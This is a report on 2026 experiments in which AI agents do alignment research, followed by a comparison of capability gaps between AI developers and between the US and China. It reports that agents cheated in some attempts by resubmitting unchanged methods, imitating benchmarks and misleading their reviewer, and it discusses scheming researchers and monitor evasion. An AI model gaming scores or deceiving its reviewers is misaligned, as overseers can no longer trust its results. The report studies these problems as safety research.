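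Larsen replied that one of the scenario's supplements separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones, and that people in Washington already think in terms of a race. thezvi agrees with Ngo about the handoff and says the authors do too, but defends the dates, arguing that critics would have mocked a scenario without them. A story needs dates, but readers can easily mistake them for estimates. In AI 2040, the AIs start building superintelligence soon after they take over in 2040, and Alexander says this timing is only there to keep the story moving.

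## Experiments with AIs doing alignment research

Nobody knows how much AIs will speed up safety research, but experiments in 2026 began to show which parts of it they can already do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour and beat the best ideas of experienced researchers within hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on two research questions with no score to improve. They did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

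### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen and colleagues, who did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and could measure with public benchmarks.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model the agents retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini |
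| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
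| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five more, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted its code to another copy of Opus 4.8 for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with the other agents. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

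The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model scored 60% on a benchmark before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

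The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to Petri, an auditing tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The size of the improvement varied a lot. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed only 23% and 29%.

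Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or misled the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming AI researcher would.

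### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

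The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

Anthropic's researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the best one will be partly due to luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

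The experiment doesn't give a research multiplier either. The agents took 6.4 hours to outscore ideas that people had up to eight hours to develop, which is about the same calendar time. Finding the multiplier would require measuring how long people would take to match the agents' final scores if they could also run experiments and learn from the results.

The difference in cost is clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, and one idea that took a human researcher all eight hours would cost $1,200. A company with enough chips could therefore afford to run this kind of search on hundreds of failures at once.

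Human direction didn't seem to help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. That is encouraging for automating the work, but the agents in both groups had read the same human research first. In the sycophancy test, agents closed 29% of the gap with that reading and 21% without it, although this compares only one run of each kind.

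A smaller test came closer to the plan of using one generation of AIs to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so a model could score well and still have other problems.

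Chen and colleagues first published this work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later narrowed the claim by dropping "reliably" from the title and adding "well-characterized".

### Earlier trials in 2026

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak, and did better than methods that didn't adapt to earlier results.

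In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a trial on a problem closer to the hard part of alignment. They asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this problem with how people could supervise AIs smarter than themselves.

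The score runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would with only correct training answers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, while human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost $18,000.

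The "4x" in that headline is the ratio of the two scores, so it doesn't mean the agents worked four times faster. The people also had a narrower job. Claw Times reports that they spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, whereas the agents could propose new ones.

The result is still impressive, but the agents could improve their score only because the experimenters already had the correct answers and could score the strong model against them. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do won't have those answers. Even if an agent finds a method that works very well on problems with known answers, researchers would still have to decide whether to trust it on problems without them.

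### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the parts of research that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing what to study and recognising when an approach has failed. They gave AI agents the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' answers in detail.

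One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, and further credit for running experiments.

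The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the eleven co-authors who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

But the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores are clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones too soon, and presented weak negative results as important findings. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data, failed, and argued that no such method could work, a conclusion that one of the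 authors called "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer read both agents' drafts across fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended accepting one. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise had much the same problems. It spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly, and the budget ran out in just over two days.

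Two questions are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AIs had written the papers they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the test. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its ability to do advanced AI research. Later models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

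### Which kind of problem the final work will be

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in model capability can't explain why Chen's agents succeeded and Kirgis's failed. The software around the model differed, but the most likely explanation is the task. Chen's agents found out soon after each attempt whether it had worked, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like, and they were bad at it.

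Alignment work before handoff includes both kinds of problem. Chen's results suggest that agents could make quick progress once a company has tests it can trust. They provide much less evidence about how long it would take to build those tests, because people chose and validated the benchmarks before the agents started. Building those tests is most of the work during the pause in the AI 2040 roadmap.

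Tests for scheming are the hardest to build, and no existing score can show whether an AI is trustworthy or only recognised the test. The work that determines whether a handoff is safe therefore looks much more like the questions Kirgis's agents failed to answer.

More capable agents could fail in a less obvious way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could lead a developer to trust a system that isn't aligned, even if no AI sabotages the work. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so the results could contain systematic errors that neither the humans nor the AIs notice. The two rejected papers were so poor that experts could easily spot their flaws. If later agents write convincing papers before they learn to choose good experiments, their mistakes will be harder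 to catch.

Checking the AIs' results would also take time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each needed days of an expert's attention. If AIs produced 100 important results during a pause and each took an expert two days to check, ten experts would need 20 working days, or about a month. That month would count as unaccelerated work in the lead formula. This estimate assumes that the experts judge each result correctly the first time.

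Even problems with a clear score may become slower to work on. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If each of the 150 attempts needed two days of observation instead of a short training run, five agents working in parallel would take 60 days. The developer could run more attempts at once, but the agents would have fewer chances to learn from earlier ones.

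Some evidence suggests that AIs' research judgement will improve. According to gentic.news's summary of a June 2026 Anthropic report, Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose during research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than planning months of research, but it is one of the skills missing from the rejected papers.

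Kirgis and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. If AIs can judge research better than they can produce it, developers could use those judgements to train AIs to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good work or would reject every paper.

### Whether the automated research window has opened

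There is little direct evidence on whether the automated research window has opened, because companies have published more about their use of AI for research in general than for alignment. Most of the figures also come from the companies' own measurements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", the company's term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

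The agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

Waiting for a person can greatly reduce the speed advantage of AI labour. If an agent takes 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a human six hours, it works 18 times faster. If it also has to wait an hour for someone to answer a question, the task takes 80 minutes and the speedup falls to 4.5 times. The developer could run other agents in the meantime, but only if it had other useful work that didn't depend on the answer.

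Later that month, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working without people). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

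Anthropic measured how much of the work Claude does from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, which means Anthropic relied partly on Claude to measure Claude's own contribution.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't show how much time Claude saves on them.

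In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff (also reported by gentic.news), the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. Taken at face value, that is above the threefold increase in AI R&D labour at which the AI 2040 roadmap expects companies to start relying on AIs for safety research.

But people are poor at estimating this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

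Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. That can be true even if the staff are right about their output, because the poll asked about labour. If AI makes labour four times faster but a third of development time goes on things that labour can't shorten, such as waiting for computing power, progress doubles. If that share is larger, progress less than doubles.

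The newest outside check is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR, which had access to private information at Anthropic, agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

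Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A company that wants to protect its lead has a reason to keep such evidence secret, even though governments would need it to judge whether that lead is long enough.

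None of these measurements isolates alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes ways to track it. Anthropic's figures on computing power give a small clue. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, so safety researchers don't seem to be neglecting AI agents. That 12% is well below the 20% of AI labour that the two-month argument gives to alignment, but safety's share of AI labour could be higher or lower than its share of computing power, since some safety work needs little computing power.

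The window is probably open for alignment problems where solutions can be scored reliably, since agents can already search for solutions cheaply and people can check the results. For open-ended research, it is at most starting to open. A developer that stopped raising capabilities once it had models like Opus 4.8 could use them to fix many known failures, but would still need people to find the failures it had missed.

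## Measured gaps among US developers and between the United States and China

Public test scores suggest that another US company usually matches a leading model after two to three and a half months, and a Chinese company after six or seven. Researchers estimate these gaps by testing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and converting differences in score into time. The choice of benchmarks and the conversion method can each change the estimate by several months.

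### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected result is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

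A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty would score 73%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress. Earlier models improved by 6 points a year, so one point then equaled two months.

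In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) converted scores to months in two ways. The first was to compare Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, with two earlier OpenAI models. Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which puts it between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The second was to fit one trend line to the best US models and another to the best Chinese ones, which gave a gap of 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on exact release dates, but they can hide a sudden change in how fast one side is improving.

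Both of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the rival's present score. A developer that plans to pause needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present score. The two times are equal only if the rival covers those points as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year. It had the rival's present score six months ago, but a rival that gains 10 points a year would need 8.4 months to reach the leader's.

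Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, according to scaling01's trend lines. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking gap is 11 months, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14. The gap would be shorter than forecast if Chinese companies began to speed up their research with their own AIs.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or nearly seven

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best US models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models roughly matches the gap between the two countries.

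In an analysis covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. These two figures seem inconsistent, because gaining 8 points takes 6.9 months at 14 points a year and 6.4 months at 15 points a year.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates every model's score on many random samples of its benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if it is probably still behind. When Epoch instead requires its best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grows from four months to six.

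On 28 May, for example, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 points, and the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. The first closed model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on best estimates. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, scored 154.2. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in just 5% of the samples, Kimi K2.6 would count as level with the best closed models available before 5 February, when stronger ones came out, and the gap would be only 3.7 months.

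The remaining difference, between six months and nearly seven, exists because the best score rises in jumps. An open model that has just passed an old leader counts as matching it until the date of the next jump, even if that jump came months after the old leader's release.

Six months is the better estimate of the typical lag. Four months is closer to what a developer would assume if it wanted to be fairly sure its rival wasn't nearer than that. Both figures may be too low, since Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models.

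The gap hasn't shrunk since October 2025, when Epoch AI first measured it and found an average of three months and 7 points since 2023. By the stricter method, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still 5.9 months behind on 1 September 2026, although it was only about 5 points below the best closed model.

### How quickly US developers match one another

Seventeen models took first place on Epoch AI's ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, and half of them lost it within about seven weeks. But only nine of those changes put a different company in front, because the other eight were OpenAI models replacing earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period, in four spells lasting 2.4 to 7.1 months each.

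A company that keeps improving its models can stay in front much longer than it could if it paused, so the time a rival took to match a particular model is a better guide to the lead than how long the company stayed in front. The table gives that time for each of the 13 models that have set a new high score since September 2024, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. Another company's model counts as a match only if the best estimate of its score is at least as high.

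| Leading model | Months until another US company matched it | Months until a Chinese company matched it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 5.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 0.5 (o3) | 3.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| o3, April 2025 | 7.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 9.4 (Kimi K2.5) |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 5.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.6 (Kimi K2.5) |
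| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.0 (GLM-5.1) |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 1.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.0 (GLM-5.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0.8 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6.0 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4.1 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7.1 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 3.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.2 (Claude Fable 5) | More than 5.9 |
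| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 (Claude Fable 5) | More than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | More than 2.8 | More than 2.8 |

Counting only matches that had happened by September, another US company took a median of 3.4 months to match a model, and a Chinese company took about 6.6 months. The waits varied widely. OpenAI's o3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in just over two weeks, but no other US company matched o3 for seven months.

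Some of the longer US waits depend on tiny differences in score. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after less than three months, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro after less than two months. Epoch's uncertainty about each of these scores is well over a point, so these shortfalls mean very little. If a score within one point counts as a match, the median US wait falls from 3.4 months to about two, but the Chinese wait falls only from 6.6 months to 5.9.

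AI 2027 placed the other US developers 3–9 months behind the leader in late 2025, and Harms objected that rivals would soon be less than two months behind. The stricter count is near the low end of the scenario's range, and the looser count is close to Harms's figure.

A small change in how a lead is measured can erase it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5 points, and OpenAI hadn't matched that score by 1 September, 12 weeks later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored only 0.8 points lower, so if scores within one point count as equal, Anthropic had no lead on the day of release.

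The comparison between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro has the same problem. Epoch has no score for Mythos Preview, but scaling01 used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate a score of 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch scored it at 159.4 the following month, with a range of 156 to 167. If the models were equally capable, OpenAI was 16 days behind. If the difference in the central estimates is real, OpenAI still needed about six weeks of progress to match Mythos Preview when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, for a total lag of around two months.

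### Each developer's distance from the trend

Another way to compare developers is by when the trend line for the best models reached each developer's best score. The next table makes this comparison for 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.0 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 6.7 |
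| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6.8 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 7.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 8.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 8.5 |

Every developer is behind the trend here because Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June and projected it to later dates. No model had set a new high in the 12 weeks before 1 September. The gap between two developers is the difference between their figures. Google was about 4.5 months behind Anthropic, and OpenAI was less than one month behind.

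These distances follow a sawtooth pattern because a developer falls one month further behind for each month without a release, then makes up much of the distance at once with a new model. Google led in November 2025 and was nearly seven months behind the trend in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than five months behind at some point in 2024 or 2025.

On this measure, Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the leader than the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic had paused in September 2026, OpenAI would have had the first chance to overtake it, and the next company to do so would have been no more likely to be American than Chinese.

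### How far behind China is

Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and found the last date on which the best US score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The narrowest gap was four months.

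Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, so its estimates of past gaps can change. On its September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month behind when it came out in January 2025, well below the four-month minimum in the earlier analysis. But that release was an exception, as Chinese companies took more than seven months to match o1, the best model at the time, and more than nine to match o3.

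The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for NIST, the US government's standards institute. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the best US models. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI uses a statistical method similar to Epoch's and weights cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 24% of the time.

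In DeepSeek's own tests, by contrast, V4 Pro was about level with US models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones. On one of the private benchmarks, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so a company that mainly reported tests like these could make its model look almost level with a stronger one.

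CAISI is part of the US government, which wants US companies to lead, but Epoch's data support CAISI's estimate. Epoch's September scores put V4 Pro just below GPT-5 and about 8.5 months behind when it was released.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025.

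The institute and CAISI then tested Kimi K3. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

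The difference was larger on a test of attacks on the software that runs code in web browsers. The best US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. These results come from few tests, and the simulated network had no one defending it. They still show that the gap on similar tasks can look small or large depending on what counts as success. For example, Kimi K3 and the best US models can all finish the network attack, but only the US models do it reliably.

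None of these studies separately measures the gap in the abilities a rival would need to automate AI research, which matters most to a developer planning a pause. That gap may be shorter than average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese models are closest to US ones at programming with little supervision, and much of AI research is that kind of work.

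### How "near parity" and "seven months behind" can both be true

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best US one. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the scores behind that figure. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points on a leaderboard, about 40 more than China's Dola-Seed-2.0.

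Ratings of this kind usually work like chess ratings. People choose between two models' answers, and a 40-point advantage means they prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between two ratings has little meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce a 2.7% gap to 1.6% without changing any model.

The same data can also be used to estimate the gap in months. OpenAI's o1 had about 1,406 points in February 2025, so the US score rose by about 97 points in 13 months. At that rate, a gain of 40 points takes a little over five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, but it shows that someone could accurately report either near parity or a five-month lag from the same leaderboard. Similarly, seven months of progress on the ECI is only about 8 points, or 5% of the best score.

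In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the US lead had narrowed on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of about 3%, compared with 9% in May. If these scores are percentages of correct answers, the DeepSeek model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese.

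Some claims of parity rest on narrower tests. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing website interfaces. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further, writing that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind.

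scaling01 found that Moonshot's own results could support only part of that claim. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The list had no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

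The choice of index had a similar effect. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind, or 2.9 months when measured by trend lines. More than half of that index consists of short programming problems and tasks that models carry out as agents. scaling01 considers it a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but prefers the ECI for general capability.

Chinese companies can do well on public benchmarks without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies, whatever their country, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. By its account, the scores of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, are real, but the model is probably narrower than its US competitors. Such a model could match an older leading model on many tests and still be worse at tasks that no benchmark covers.

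The broad and private tests are more informative for a pausing developer, because AIs that take over alignment work would have to handle many unfamiliar problems. But a careless rival might not need such broad ability to keep raising capabilities. If strong programming skills were enough to speed up its research, the narrower tests would give better warning.

### Estimates from late 2026

The most recent estimates put China six to seven months behind the United States. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours reported that the best Chinese models score about as well as US models did six and a half months earlier. In December, ChinaTalk estimated the gap at six to seven months. ChinaTalk relies mainly on Epoch's work, so these sources provide little independent confirmation.

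In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also cited an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that the gap could grow to nine. Kimi K3 had come close to the US models on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but by November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. scaling01's trend lines for that index projected that Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027. The November scores make this look much less likely.

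The table below lists the main measurements. "Wait" is the time until a rival matched a leading model, and "lag" is the time since the leader reached the rival's score.

| Gap | Method | Date | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months; about 2 with a one-point tolerance | Median wait, from ECI scores by Epoch AI | September 2024 to September 2026 | Leading models and the next US company to match them |
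| 6.6 months; 5.9 with a one-point tolerance | Median wait, from the same scores | September 2024 to September 2026 | Leading models and the first Chinese company to match them |
| Less than 1 month | Difference in distance from the ECI trend | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 7 months (range 4–14) | Average daily lag with a one-point tolerance, by Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models |
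| About 8 months | Lag on benchmarks in five fields, by CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models |
| 4.4–5.3 months; 6.1 by trend lines | Lag on the ECI, by scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models |
| About 1.5 months; 2.9 by trend lines | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models |
| 11 months | Forecast wait from ECI trend lines, by scaling01 | April 2026 to March 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview and future Chinese models |
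| 3 months, 7 points | Average lag on the ECI, by Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best closed and open-weight models |
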